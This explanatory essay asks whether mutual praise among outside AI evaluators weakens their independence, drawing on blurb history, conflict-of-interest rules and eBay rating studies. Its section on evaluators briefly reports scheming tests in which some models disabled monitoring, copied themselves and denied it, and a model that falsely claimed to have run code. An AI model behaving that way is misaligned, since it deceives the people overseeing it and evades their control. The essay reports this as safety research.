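# Logrolling among AI evaluators: does mutual praise compromise independent safety assessment?

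## Reciprocal book blurbs, and the outside groups that evaluate AI

Logrolling means trading favours. Writers do it when they publicly praise a colleague's book partly because the colleague has praised theirs, or may do so later. A few organisations outside the AI companies now test the most capable AI models and publish findings about how dangerous those models are. These organisations sometimes vouch in public for one another and for the companies they assess. The question is whether they are logrolling too, and whether it makes their safety findings less independent.

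### What a blurb is

A blurb is a short piece of signed praise that a publisher prints on a book's cover or in its advertising. The word also covers the publisher's own unsigned jacket copy and lines taken from newspaper reviews. The kind that invites logrolling is what the literary scholar Michael Maguire, in *The Literary Blurb Economy*, calls the solicited peer blurb, which a fellow writer supplies at the request of the author, agent or publisher. That writer chooses to lend their name, whereas a reviewer usually has no say over whether the publisher quotes the review on the paperback.

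The first famous American blurb came from a letter Ralph Waldo Emerson wrote to Walt Whitman in 1855, admiring *Leaves of Grass*. The next year, Whitman stamped a line from it in gold on the spine of the second edition without asking Emerson, who was not pleased. Peer praise on covers stayed rare until the twentieth century, when publishers began to advertise on dust jackets. The humorist Gelett Burgess coined the word "blurb" for the jacket of a 1906 book, which showed a "Miss Belinda Blurb" shouting about the book's merits. Ernest Hemingway's *In Our Time* (1925) had six blurbs on the front and another on the back, and Hemingway partly blamed them for its weak sales because they "put the reader on the defensive". Blurbs nevertheless spread through literary fiction after the Second World War.

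Over time, blurbs stopped including reservations. When Norman Mailer blurbed James Jones's *From Here to Eternity* in 1951, he wrote of "powerful virtues and serious faults" and asked the publisher not to trim it. The paperback of Chang-rae Lee's *Native Speaker* (1995) has sixteen extracts from reviews, none longer than three words. Maguire concludes that the name under a blurb now matters far more than its wording. A shopper who sees "Suspenseful" signed by Stephen King mostly learns that King recommends the book. Maguire also finds Mailer's mixed verdict more persuasive than pure praise, which seems right, because readers learn very little from an endorser who only ever praises.

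The novelist Bill Morris described how blurbs come about in The Millions' *To Blurb or Not to Blurb?* (2011). Someone in his agent's office persuaded the bestselling author Nelson DeMille to read an early copy of Morris's second novel, and DeMille sent back a comparison with Graham Greene. Morris thought the comparison was absurd but let the publisher print it. Years later, an old friend asked Morris for a blurb. He agreed before reading a page, then worried about what to do if the book was bad, and was relieved to find it good. Toby Cox, a New York bookseller, told Morris that most blurbs probably come from some connection, such as a friendship or a shared editor or agent, and that he discounted them for that reason.

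Nobody seems to know how many books blurbs sell, and publishers cannot easily separate a blurb's effect from everything else that influences sales. The novelist Colum McCann, who had received sixteen requests for blurbs in one week, told Morris that blurbs had helped his own novel get into shops. Cox, who ran a shop, said they generally did not affect what he ordered. But a new novelist has little other evidence of quality to show before reviews and prizes arrive. Maguire reports that agents now encourage authors to collect blurbs for unsold manuscripts, where they serve as letters of recommendation.

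Most blurbs come from established writers praising newcomers. Maguire looked at thousands of books and found almost no junior writers blurbing senior ones, since a junior writer has no prestige to lend. This limits direct swapping, because a debut novelist can't return the favor to Stephen King. Writers of roughly equal standing can, and they often blurb one another.

### "Logrolling in Our Time"

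Kurt Andersen and Graydon Carter founded the satirical monthly *Spy* in New York in 1986, and it closed in 1998. In the late 1980s it began a recurring feature called "Logrolling in Our Time". The editors printed one author's praise for a second author's book next to the second author's praise for the first, without comment. Morris, a devoted reader of the column, recalled in The Millions that it gave him his first hint that the business was not the gentleman's game people in publishing pretended it was.

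By Maguire's account, the November 1989 issue printed praise for Philip Caputo's writing from William Styron, Tim O'Brien and Nicholas Proffitt, alongside Caputo's praise for a book by each of the three. Penguin Random House's page for *Indian Country*, a novel Caputo published in 1987, still quotes O'Brien as saying that it "goes far beyond anything I have encountered in the literature of Vietnam", though *Spy* may have picked a different line. Caputo, O'Brien and Proffitt had all written about the Vietnam War, so an editor looking for someone to judge a book by one of them would naturally have thought of the other two, but the column's layout left no room for that sort of explanation.

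*Logrolling in our time*, a blog post written ten years after *Spy* folded, is a good imitation of the magazine's paired blurbs (Lippard, 2008). It quotes the conservative writer Dinesh D'Souza declaring that *The Mind of the Market* "is Michael Shermer at his best", and then Shermer, who edits the magazine *Skeptic*, calling D'Souza "a first-rate scholar whom I feel absolutely compelled to read". Unlike *Spy*, Lippard added his own opinion, which was that neither man is a first-rate scholar.

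The two blurbs are weaker evidence of logrolling than they first appear. Shermer begins his by saying that he passionately disagrees with some of D'Souza's positions. Tim Callahan also reviewed the same D'Souza book in *Skeptic*, the magazine Shermer edits, and Lippard describes the review as definitely critical. The two men's public praise for each other, whether or not they arranged it, did not stop Shermer's magazine from criticizing D'Souza's book.

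*Spy* also listed traded blurbs and traded reviews together without distinguishing them. Blurbs aren't presented as especially impartial, and most readers know that somebody asked for them, but readers expect a reviewer to have no tie to the author. Writers have long understood this difference, even when they ignored it. Before Andrew Lytle's first novel was published in 1936, his close friend Allen Tate offered either to blurb it or to review it in a New York journal. Maguire notes that the two men treated these as alternatives, so Tate could not do both. Either would have helped Lytle, but only the review would have presented a friend's help as a disinterested judgement.

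An outside assessment of an AI model is more like a book review than a blurb, because its whole value to the reader depends on the assessor having no reason to be kind.

### Complaints from 1838 onwards

*Spy* presented an old complaint in a new layout. In *Quip*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2021) collected examples of the phrase "review each other's books" and its variants. The earliest is from April 1838, when the *Morning Advertiser* remarked that authors sometimes review their own books and sometimes each other's. In 1866 the *Edinburgh Evening Courant* complained of a "little knot of mediocrities and parasites" who did the same. The *Wakefield Free Press* praised a man in 1890 for living far from the "mutual admiration circles" whose members review one another.

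The sharpest account of this mutual praise is in *Clash*, a 1929 novel by the British member of parliament Ellen Wilkinson. She describes a Bloomsbury circle that made itself famous by hailing each member's slender new book as the work of a new Chekhov or a more sensitive Dostoevsky. She explains why it worked: "Most people read the reviews and not the books". In her account, the public wanted to be told which book mattered that season and did not intend to check.

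By the 1960s the *New York Review of Books* had become a lasting target of the joke. Alan Levy wrote in 1968 that it could easily be renamed the "New York Review of Each Other's Books", and O'Toole at first thought he was the person most likely to have coined the phrase. The researcher James Eric Lawson later found a 1974 history of the magazine that suggests the historian Richard Hofstadter coined it, perhaps as early as 1963.

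These complaints come mostly from people outside the circle in question, and none documents a bargain. A long series of similar complaints shows that readers find the pattern suspicious as soon as they see it, but not how often they were right.

### Affiliation or cronyism

Maguire gives the fullest defence of blurbs, and thinks critics have been too quick to dismiss them as cronyism. He argues that a blurb both recommends a book and places its author among similar writers. For example, Chinua Achebe's praise for a novel by Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie encouraged readers to see her as part of a Nigerian tradition. Ben Lerner, Maggie Nelson, Sheila Heti and other writers whom critics now group under "autofiction" have blurbed one another in overlapping pairs. Maguire says this "is no conspiracy". Many of them say in interviews that they admire one another's work and see themselves as part of the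 same trend.

To test the idea beyond anecdotes, Maguire mapped over 12,000 blurbs exchanged among 2,519 authors, then a smaller network of 2,944 blurbs among 528 better-known authors. Each author is a point and each blurb is a link, and writers with many links in common sit close together. The clusters partly follow style and genre, but they also follow institutions. Six writers whose work has little in common, including Jesmyn Ward, Charles Baxter and Celeste Ng, had each exchanged at least two blurbs within their group, and all six had taught or studied at the University of Michigan. Graduates of the writing programme at Iowa mostly sit in a different part of the map from graduates of Columbia's.

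Blurbs do not always follow alliances. Jonathan Franzen and Ben Marcus argued in print about the worth of experimental fiction, yet they sit near each other on the map, and both wrote blurbs for the same book by Diane Williams. The absence of mutual praise is not good evidence of distance either. The editor Gordon Lish has no blurb links with most of the writers he championed, perhaps, Maguire suggests, to avoid a charge of nepotism.

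In a small field, then, some people will admire each other's work without having struck a deal. Any two of the 528 authors are at most six steps apart. That is partly because of how Maguire built the sample, which generally included only authors with blurb links to at least three others in the network and leaves out writers whom nobody blurbs. Even so, people who work on the same subject meet each other, read each other's work and form opinions of it, and many of those opinions will be favourable.

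Even so, the praise may not be a good guide to quality. Maguire himself says the blurb economy is not an open market, because authors do not read every manuscript and endorse the ones they like best. Figures in E. Thomalla's 2026 history of the blurb support this. Among the English-language titles in the catalogues of the German publisher Rowohlt, nearly 90 per cent of the author pairs linked by a blurb had published with the same house. A blurb can be sincere and still exist only because two people share a publisher, so readers miss equally good books whose authors had no connections.

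The large publisher Simon & Schuster has come to a similar view. In 2025 it announced that it would no longer expect its authors to seek blurbs, though its covers can still carry praise from writers who love a book. Sean Manning, the publisher of its main imprint, explained in *Publishers Weekly* that the custom "often rewards connections over talent" and takes up authors' time. The critic Camille Paglia had called for an end to advance blurbs in 1991, without much effect.

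Some well-known writers had already set their own limits on blurbing. William Gaddis refused for most of his life to give blurbs, telling a friend who had asked for one that the practice "reeks a bit of self-advertisement". Vladimir Nabokov turned down a request in 1963, saying he was against blurbs by friendly fellow writers, although the jacket of his own *Pnin* had carried five of them six years earlier. Thomas Pynchon has blurbed about 25 works of fiction in a long career, and Maguire thinks that is few enough for readers to believe he means each one.

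### Who evaluates AI models

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called developers. They test their own models and publish the results, usually in a long document released with the model and often called a system card. Because developers have an interest in how those results look, outside organisations called third-party evaluators do some of the testing or review the developers' safety claims. There are few of these evaluators, and they specialise.

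METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies how much AI models can do without human help. It began in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center and became independent at the end of 2023. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's researchers time skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to how long the people took. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, introduced the method. It put the time horizon of the best model at the time at around fifty minutes, which later models far exceeded, and found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

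Apollo Research, in London, tests whether AI models scheme, meaning that they pursue a goal while hiding this from the people in charge of them. In a typical test, the researchers give the model a goal and a set of files, including a planted memo showing that its overseers intend to get in the way, for instance by replacing it. They then watch whether the model disables the monitoring or copies itself elsewhere, and question it afterwards to see whether it admits what it did. Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) that five of the models they tested did at least some of this.

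The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test how well models can hack into computer systems and how much they could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They also try to get past the safeguards that developers put around their models, to find out how much effort it takes. The US government's counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

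SecureBio, an American non-profit that works on biological risks, built the Virology Capabilities Test with academic partners. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory. Jasper Götting and colleagues reported in 2025 that expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, builds software for reading large numbers of model transcripts and finding odd behaviour. In April 2025 its researchers published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3, which found that the model often claimed to have run code when it had no means of doing so. When challenged, the model defended the claim, in one case by saying that it had run the code on a laptop. Several private firms do similar work, particularly on hacking. Evaluators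 also have a membership body, the AI Evaluator Forum, which issues shared standards and statements.

These groups mostly publish the results of model tests like the ones above, which may appear on the evaluator's own website, in the developer's system card, or in both. An evaluator may also review a risk report, which is a developer's own argument about how dangerous its models are. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the chance that its models would sabotage the work people gave them. Such a reviewer may run few new experiments, and mainly reads the argument, asks for the evidence behind it, and says publicly which parts are sound.

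Outside evaluators also investigate incidents in which a model has done something it should not have, going through the records to try to establish what happened and why. The developer holds most of those records and employs most of the people who understand them, so evaluators need a good deal of cooperation from the company they are investigating.

None of this amounts to an audit in the accounting sense. An auditor checks a company against a stated standard and issues a formal opinion, which most AI evaluators do not yet do. In 2024 METR said that people should not consider it an auditor, and its founder, Beth Barnes, described its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. That was a fair description, since METR was still working out its measurement methods. It also meant that METR's praise carried less formal weight than outsiders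 tended to give it.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 developers committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with continuing, employee-like access. Before that, an evaluator usually got access to a nearly finished model for a few weeks or less, tested it through the same kind of connection that a paying customer would use, and wrote up the results as the release date approached.

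Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models at all. An evaluator who arrives shortly before release does not see how the company trained the model, what worried its staff, or what the model did in the months when only employees could use it. Someone who works inside the company week after week can examine all of this and notice when the official account leaves something out.

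The same access makes the evaluator's findings harder for others to check. Once a model is public, other researchers can repeat a test on it and catch a mistake, but they can't recheck the internal documents an embedded evaluator read or the conversations the evaluator had with the company's engineers. Wilkinson's Bloomsbury readers could have checked the praise by reading the books. The public will have the embedded evaluator's report, the developer's response, and whatever other evaluators say about the person who wrote it. Those other evaluators are a small group of specialists of roughly equal standing, many of whom know one another, so they are in much the same position as the novelists who were best placed to return a blurb.

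## What logrolling is, and how it differs from peer review and conflict of interest

Praise counts as logrolling only when it is given partly because of other praise, already received or hoped for. An evaluator who is well placed to return a favour may never do so. Two evaluators who have each publicly praised the other have made a reciprocal endorsement, which anyone can confirm by reading what they published. Whether either was logrolling depends on their reasons, which readers can rarely determine from the published words.

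The word "partly" matters because few people would praise a report they thought worthless just because its author had been kind to them. More plausibly, a past kindness decides a close call, turns "useful" into "outstanding", or prompts a comment from someone who would otherwise not have bothered. One test is whether the evaluator would have given the same praise, in the same words, if the other party had never praised them and never would. If so, it isn't logrolling, however suspicious it looks.

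Logrolling also means trading votes in a legislature. A traded vote still counts in full, but readers treat praise as evidence of quality, and praise is weaker evidence when something other than quality helped produce it.

### Gratitude, good manners and shared taste

Logrolling can happen without a bargain. The economics paper *Why social preferences matter* (2002) distinguishes two reasons for returning a kindness. Reciprocal people return it even when they have nothing more to gain, while people who cooperate in repeated dealings do so because they expect a future benefit. An evaluator might likewise praise a colleague's report out of gratitude, or in the hope of a compliment next year. Either is logrolling if the past or hoped-for kindness changed what the evaluator said in public. The evaluator who hopes for a compliment may deserve more blame, but both mislead the reader in the same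 way, and a rule against deals would not prevent praise given out of gratitude.

Reciprocity is also much broader than logrolling. A grateful evaluator might share data with a colleague or buy them dinner, and still write an honest review of the colleague's next report.

A club norm against criticising colleagues differs from logrolling in that members go easy on each other because they are members, whether or not the colleague has ever praised them. The norm mostly produces silence, so collecting compliments would not reveal it. A critic would have to check whether members criticise outsiders more readily than they criticise one another.

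Writers who share a taste, as the "autofiction" novelists do, can praise each other without trading favours. AI evaluators have similar reasons to agree, since people who think dangerous capabilities deserve careful measurement will tend to admire others who measure them carefully.

### Peer review

At a scientific journal, people in a small field also judge one another's work. But an editor picks the reviewers, and the author usually doesn't learn their names, so can't easily return a favour or retaliate. Everyone expects the reviewers to find faults, and the author has to answer their criticisms before the paper appears. Blurbs have none of these safeguards, and almost nobody prints an unfavourable one. Ishmael Reed is an exception. *The Literary Blurb Economy* notes that the jacket of his 1972 novel *Mumbo Jumbo* carried nine hostile extracts from reviews of his earlier books.

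Logrolling is a reason for praising work, so it can occur within a procedure such as peer review. A reviewer who guesses the author's name, and remembers that the author was generous to them last year, can return the favour anonymously.

Public reviews of developers' risk reports fall between a journal review and a blurb. The reviewer can find fault, as a journal reviewer would, but no editor mediates between reviewer and developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations typically happen because a developer has opted in or has commissioned and paid for them.

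### Conflict of interest

In *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a US National Academies committee defined a conflict of interest in medicine as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. For an AI evaluator, the primary interest is an accurate finding. The committee's examples of secondary interests include money, career advancement, recognition, and favours to friends and colleagues. Most policies concentrate on money, which the committee thought reasonable because money is easier to measure than friendship, though not necessarily more corrupting.

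By this definition, a conflict exists whether or not it sways anyone. Two evaluators who review each other's work have a conflict even if both are scrupulous. Logrolling is one abuse that could result. The committee made a similar distinction, saying that once a gift has distorted someone's judgement, the problem is mainly some other offence, such as scientific misconduct or a kickback, rather than a conflict of interest.

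People accused of a conflict of interest often reply that they would never let it affect them. The committee answered that outsiders usually cannot tell what motivated a decision, and that a serious attempt to find out would be slow and intrusive. That is a good reason to write rules about ties instead of investigating motives case by case. It also makes logrolling much harder to prove than a conflict of interest, because proving logrolling requires showing motive.

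The committee would judge the severity of a conflict by the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. It would also consider how much harm a swayed judgement could do and whether anyone would hold the person to account. A colleague's kind remark has little value, but the committee cited research suggesting that even small gifts can influence people without their noticing. AI evaluators also have wide discretion because their methods are still developing.

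Review by colleagues is one of the committee's ways to reduce the danger, but it works only if the reviewers have no conflicts of interest themselves. Such reviewers are hard to find in a field this small.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Companies choose and pay the accountants who audit them, so accountants have had to decide what independence means. The profession's international ethics code (IESBA, 2025) divides it into two parts. Independence of mind, which others call independence in fact, is the ability to reach a conclusion "without being affected by influences that compromise professional judgment". Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead "a reasonable and informed third party" to conclude that the accountant's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. This hypothetical third party need not be an accountant, but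 must know the relevant facts and understand them well enough to judge fairly.

The American rule for auditors of public companies is similar. Munter (2022) explains it in *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence*, on behalf of the accounting staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission. An auditor fails the test if they are incapable of impartial judgement, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they were. Munter complains that some firms treat the rule's list of banned arrangements as a checklist and forget the general standard behind it. This seems relevant to AI evaluators, since a list of banned arrangements would probably leave out an exchange of compliments.

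Evaluators can lose independence in fact while still appearing independent, as two would if they secretly traded praise. They can also lose only the appearance of independence, as two old friends would if they judged each other's work honestly.

Both accounting tests use an *informed* outsider, which protects evaluators from being judged by people who have seen only two flattering quotations. For a similar reason, the National Academies committee disliked policies that contrast "actual" with "perceived" conflicts. It thought a loose idea of appearances lets uninformed people cast doubt on proper conduct, and that calling a conflict merely "perceived" makes it sound less serious than it is. The accountants' distinction avoids both problems, because it is between a tie having swayed an evaluator's judgement and there being good reason to suspect that it has. An evaluator can have a real conflict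 of interest and still be independent in fact.

### Praising colleagues and praising developers

Accounting rules are mainly about auditors and their clients. IESBA, for example, defines a "familiarity threat" as the danger that an accountant will become too sympathetic to a client or employer after a long or close relationship. In AI, the equivalent relationship is between an evaluator and a developer. Evidence that evaluators are too kind to one another is not evidence that they are too kind to developers, or vice versa.

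The harm is also less direct when an evaluator overpraises another evaluator rather than a developer's risk report. The public trusts the second evaluator too much, which matters only when that evaluator gets something wrong. Overpraising a risk report misleads the public about how dangerous a model is.

Developers can offer an evaluator much more than its colleagues can, who mainly have their good opinion to give. According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and which results become public. An evaluator that went easy on a developer to keep its access would have a serious independence problem, but it would be trading praise for access. This would be logrolling only if the evaluator wanted the developer's praise in return. That could happen, since a developer's public compliment might help a young organisation raise money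 or recruit staff.

### What a pair of quotations proves

*Spy*'s paired quotations prove that the writers in each pair praised each other, but both may have been sincere, because like-minded people praise each other anyway.

Chance alone would have given the magazine some examples. Suppose a field has thirty writers, and each publicly praises five of the others, chosen at random. There are 435 possible pairs, and the probability that the two writers in any given pair praise each other is (5/29)², or about 3 per cent. On average, about thirteen pairs will praise each other even though nobody has returned a favour. Shared taste should raise that number.

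*Spy*'s editors also chose which pairs to print. They left out writers who praised a colleague and got no praise back, and friends who panned each other's novels, so their collection can't show how common logrolling is.

To learn more from a pair of reciprocal compliments, a critic would need to know whether the second was a response to the first, and whether people who have received praise judge the same work more kindly than people who haven't. Researchers can measure this in some online markets and parts of science. It would also help to know whether either party ever criticises the other. Without such evidence, reciprocal compliments mainly give an outsider a reason to ask about the relationship.

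### Four invented cases

Suppose that two evaluators, Alder and Birch, jointly write a standard for independent evaluations. A year later, each announces that the other complies with it. If the standard requires something specific, such as a published list of funders, compliance is a fact that Alder could confirm for any organisation. If it requires "adequate rigour", each could approve the other as a favour. An outsider would have some reason to worry in either case, because both organisations are applying a test that they wrote and have an interest in defending. IESBA calls a related danger a "self-review threat", the risk that someone will not properly evaluate the results of their own earlier judgement.

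Evaluators write standards together. The invitation to the launch of Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* promised a new standard for independent evaluations. This is natural in a young field, since few people outside it know enough to write a standard.

In the second case, a researcher from Alder and another from Birch are two of forty co-authors on a paper about auditing. A journalist later asks the Alder researcher about Birch's latest report, and the researcher calls it excellent. Nothing here suggests praise in return for praise. Joint authorship isn't a reliable sign of agreement either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and it states that being an author does not mean endorsing every claim or speaking for an employer. Still, the journalist's readers would probably want to know that the two researchers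 had worked together.

In the third case, Birch praises Alder's work in March. In April, Birch publishes a report that Alder's staff think is badly flawed, but they keep quiet because of the earlier praise. The definition of logrolling excludes this case because Alder has not praised anything. But the motive is the same, and the public may lose more than it would from an undeserved compliment, since it never gets the warning. Outsiders can hardly ever observe this kind of silence.

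In the last case, Alder publishes a harsh review that rejects the safety argument in a developer's risk report, and ends by thanking the developer's staff for their openness. The developer replies by praising Alder's rigour. If someone quoted only the thanks and the praise, they would look like a trade and mislead readers about the review.

### How much a tie reduces the value of praise

A reader can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to discount praise from a reviewer with a tie to the party being reviewed. The rule compares how likely the praise would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false, and the comparison determines how far the reader should change their mind. The numbers in this example are invented.

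Imagine 100 safety reports, 60 of them sound. An untied reviewer praises 90 per cent of the sound reports and 30 per cent of the unsound ones, and criticises the rest. The reviewer therefore praises 54 sound reports and 12 unsound ones. Before hearing from the reviewer, a reader should think that any given report has a 60 per cent chance of being sound. After hearing praise, the chance is

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 82 per cent.

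Now suppose the reviewer has a tie to the reports' authors. Half the time, the reviewer praises a report regardless of its quality, and the other half, the reviewer judges it as the untied reviewer would. The tied reviewer therefore praises 95 per cent of the sound reports and 65 per cent of the unsound ones, so the praise raises the chance that a report is sound only to about 69 per cent.

| What the reader sees | Sound reports (of 60) | Unsound reports (of 40) | Chance that the report is sound |
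|---|---|---|---|
| Praise from an untied reviewer | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| Praise from a tied reviewer | 57 | 26 | 69% |
| Criticism from an untied reviewer | 6 | 28 | 18% |
| Criticism from a tied reviewer | 3 | 14 | 18% |

In this model, criticism from either reviewer lowers the chance to about 18 per cent. The tied reviewer criticises half as many reports, but the tie only produces praise, so any criticism must come from an honest judgement.

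Suspicion makes praise less reassuring even when it is mistaken. A reader who thinks there is an even chance that the reviewer is tied should be only about 74 per cent confident after hearing praise. If the reviewer was untied, the reader has lost about a third of the reassurance that the praise should have given. An honest evaluator therefore has a practical reason to care about independence in appearance.

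Several endorsements can be much stronger evidence than one. If five untied reviewers judge a report independently and all praise it, the chance that it is sound rises above 99 per cent. If the five are tied but still judge separately, their praise raises it to about 91 per cent. But if one untied reviewer praises the report and the others just repeat that judgement, the chance stays at 82 per cent, however many others there are.

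The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that agreement among experts need not count for more when their judgements are not independent. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general. A second endorsement might still carry some weight if the reviewer would have refused to endorse some bad reports. For example, if a second reviewer endorses every sound report that the first has praised but only half of the unsound ones, the second endorsement raises the chance that a report is sound from 82 to 90 per cent.

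The model makes several assumptions that could easily be wrong:

- The tie might be weaker. If the reviewer gives automatic praise only a tenth of the time, praise still raises the chance to about 79 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure for AI evaluators.
- Reviewers can say nothing. If a tie turned half of a reviewer's criticisms into silence and never produced false praise, then praise would keep its full value. Silence would be as bad a sign as criticism, but only to a reader who knew that the reviewer had read the report.
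- Criticism can have bad motives too. *Why social preferences matter* describes reciprocal people as answering hostile acts with hostile ones, so a reviewer might attack a report to get revenge. That criticism would deserve a discount.
- A reviewer might add a small complaint for show. Sinclair Lewis's blurb for Robert Penn Warren's *All the King's Men* ended with a complaint about how Warren had portrayed Black southerners. *The Literary Blurb Economy* suggests that the publishers may have kept it as a sign of authenticity. The 18 per cent figure applies only when the reviewer thinks the report is unsound.
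- Safety reports are rarely just sound or unsound. A reviewer may accept the evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous and reject the argument that the developer would notice if it could.

The model also assumes that readers know about the tie. A reader who doesn't will treat tied praise as untied, and think the report has an 82 per cent chance of being sound when the correct figure is 69 per cent.

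### The argument against mutual praise

The argument that mutual praise makes AI evaluators' safety findings less independent, and misleads the public, has four premises:

1. Evaluators exchange public praise.
2. The exchange loosens the link between praise and quality.
3. The resulting leniency carries over to their assessments of developers.
4. Readers do not discount for it.

The public record can show reciprocal endorsements, but showing that one compliment was given for another requires more evidence. The second premise concerns the strength of the effect. In the calculation above, the result depended heavily on whether the reviewer gave automatic praise half the time or a tenth of the time.

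The third premise is the least obvious, since plenty of people are polite to their colleagues and hard on large companies. It could be true in two ways. Evaluators might get into the habit of being kind to each other and extend it to developers. Or Birch might publish a lenient assessment of a developer's model, and Alder might not point out the mistakes because Birch is a friend. The assessment would then go uncorrected even if Alder was strict with developers in its own work.

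If the fourth premise is false, readers are not deceived, but they learn less than an untied reviewer could have told them, because a reader who knows about the tie correctly stops at 69 per cent. It is hard to say how well people make this adjustment. Book publishers know how blurbs come about, yet they have sometimes appeared to value them highly. *The Literary Blurb Economy* notes that when endorsements of the thriller *Just Killing Time* from John le Carré and Joseph Wambaugh turned out to be fake, the novel went back to auction and its price fell by $420,000. Some of that fall may have been due to the scandal, though, since the bidders had also learned that somebody involved with the book had invented its praise.

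## Evidence on reciprocal reviewing from markets, science and accounting

The argument against mutual praise depends on its second premise, that exchanging praise weakens the correlation between praise and quality. This would be hard to test on AI evaluators, because there are few of them and nobody has an independent measure of the quality of their work. Online markets are much easier to study because buyers and sellers rate each other millions of times and every rating has a date. The companies running these markets have also sometimes changed the rules, so economists can compare ratings from before and after.

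### Ratings on eBay

After each sale on eBay, the buyer and the seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative. Until 2007 the site posted every rating immediately, so whoever waited could see the other's rating before giving their own. Buyers had more reason to complain, since they paid first and then had to trust the seller to send the item as described.

*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) analysed 700,000 completed transactions from seven countries. About 70 per cent of traders left a rating. If buyers and sellers had decided independently, both would have left one in about 49 per cent of transactions (0.7 × 0.7), but both did so in about 64 per cent. Sellers rated the buyer 87 per cent of the time when the buyer had already rated them, and 51 per cent otherwise.

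The two ratings also tended to agree. A sale that goes badly can leave both people unhappy, but if that were the only reason, it should make little difference who rates first. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of ratings always rank transactions the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. Many sellers were apparently waiting for the buyer's rating and then returning the same one. They returned negative ratings especially quickly. Sellers who left a negative rating did so a median of 0.77 days after a negative one from the buyer, but 2.98 days after a positive one.

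Both people left a bad rating in only about 1 per cent of the transactions that both rated. Bolton and colleagues think the threat of retaliation mattered much more than retaliation itself, because buyers adapted to it. Some unhappy buyers waited for the seller to rate first. When the buyer's rating was bad and the seller's was good, the buyer had rated second more than 70 per cent of the time. Other unhappy buyers left no rating. Two thirds of the 742,829 users in one of the datasets had a perfect record, and buyers on eBay's American site gave a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating only 1.4 per cent of the time. Yet Dellarocas and Wood, whom Bolton and colleagues cite, estimated that about 21 per cent of eBay transactions left the buyer at least mildly dissatisfied.

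That estimate relies on assumptions about why people stay silent. If it is even roughly right, buyers who left no rating account for most of the criticism missing from eBay. This resembles the invented case in which Alder's staff keep quiet about a flawed report from Birch.

Reciprocity also did some good. Sellers often gave a buyer a good rating and asked for one back, or promised one in exchange. This added many satisfactory sales to the record that would otherwise have gone unreported. A market that eliminated all reciprocal ratings could therefore have too few good reports, making sales look less satisfactory than they were.

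### What changed when eBay changed the rules

In spring 2007, eBay began letting buyers score sellers from one to five stars on the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. It published only averages, and only once a seller had at least ten ratings, so sellers could not tell which buyer had given which score. Because the old public ratings continued, researchers could compare how the same buyer rated the same sale with and without the possibility that the seller would retaliate.

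About 15 per cent of buyers who gave a seller the lowest average number of stars still left a positive public rating, as did about 30 per cent of those whose stars averaged two. They had good reason to be careful, because sellers responded to buyers who gave the lowest stars with a negative rating 47 per cent of the time when the buyer's public rating was negative, but 0.4 per cent of the time when it was positive.

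These figures give a rough value for the Bayes' rule calculation, which assumed that a tied reviewer gave automatic praise half the time. If AI evaluators gave it 15 to 30 per cent of the time, as these dissatisfied buyers did, praise would raise the chance that a safety report is sound from 60 per cent to between 73 and 77 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for an untied reviewer. The increase would be a fifth to two fifths smaller than with an untied reviewer. However, eBay traders, unlike AI evaluators, are mostly strangers who may never deal with each other again. The figures also leave out buyers who never rated at all.

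Bolton and colleagues, who were advising eBay, tested the change on 192 students in a Cologne laboratory before the company made it. In each of 60 rounds, a seller auctioned an imaginary good to three bidders. The winner's payment went through automatically. The seller then chose how much of the promised quality to deliver, from 0 to 100 per cent, and kept more money by delivering less. Afterwards both could pay a small fee to rate each other. Because buyers had no way to cheat, a negative rating from a seller could only be retaliation.

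One group of students used eBay's old rules. In a second group, traders rated each other simultaneously, without seeing each other's ratings. In a third, buyers could add a quality score that the seller did not see before rating. Under the old rules, a seller with a feedback score of 10 had about a 50 per cent chance of delivering at least 90 per cent of the promised quality, compared with about 80 per cent under either alternative. This is the most direct evidence for the second premise, because the researchers knew the true quality of every good and could see that the same score was a weaker sign of quality when traders could retaliate.

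Better information also made the market more efficient. Traders under the old rules realised 47 per cent of the possible gains from trade. The extra score from buyers increased those gains by 27 per cent, and simultaneous rating increased them by 16 per cent, though the second increase could have been due to chance. But simultaneous rating also reduced the share of sellers who left a rating from about 60 per cent to 34 per cent, presumably because they could no longer get anything in return.

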